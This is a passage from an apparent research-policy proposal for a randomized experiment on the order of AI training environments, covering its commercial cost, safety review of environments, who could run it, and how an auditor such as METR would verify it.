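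The experiment could hurt the company commercially, because a valuable group, such as coding, may have to wait. When Yang, Liu and colleagues used software to choose which domain to practise next, they beat several simpler schedules, including random sampling, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Their models had at most about 3 billion parameters, so the loss at a frontier company could be larger or smaller. The company would also have to show an auditor its list of environments, but they could publish only the average effects, as with an effort record.

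For safety, the lottery shouldn't delay training that teaches the model to behave as intended, or bring forward environments that teach dangerous skills such as hacking. It should cover only environments that have already passed a safety review, and safety staff must be able to remove one at any time. The auditor would record each removal and still count the group in the half the lottery assigned it to. Dropping the group from the analysis could bias the result, since a company may be most likely to remove environments where the model improves fastest.

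### Who could run or audit the study

Groups that already train open models could run the small version of the experiment. The Allen Institute for AI develops the Olmo models and publishes their training data, so it has most of the necessary tools. Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, over three times what the small version needs. A university with access to a public supercomputer could also run it. A second group should repeat the experiment in at least one domain.

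METR is an obvious candidate to audit the developer's version, since it has already examined confidential records at Anthropic. The company would first fix the groups, their budgets and the plan for analysing the results. The auditor would then draw the order by lottery, keep the test tasks private until the midpoint, and check the company's training logs against the order drawn. Without those logs, an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had given a favourite group extra compute.
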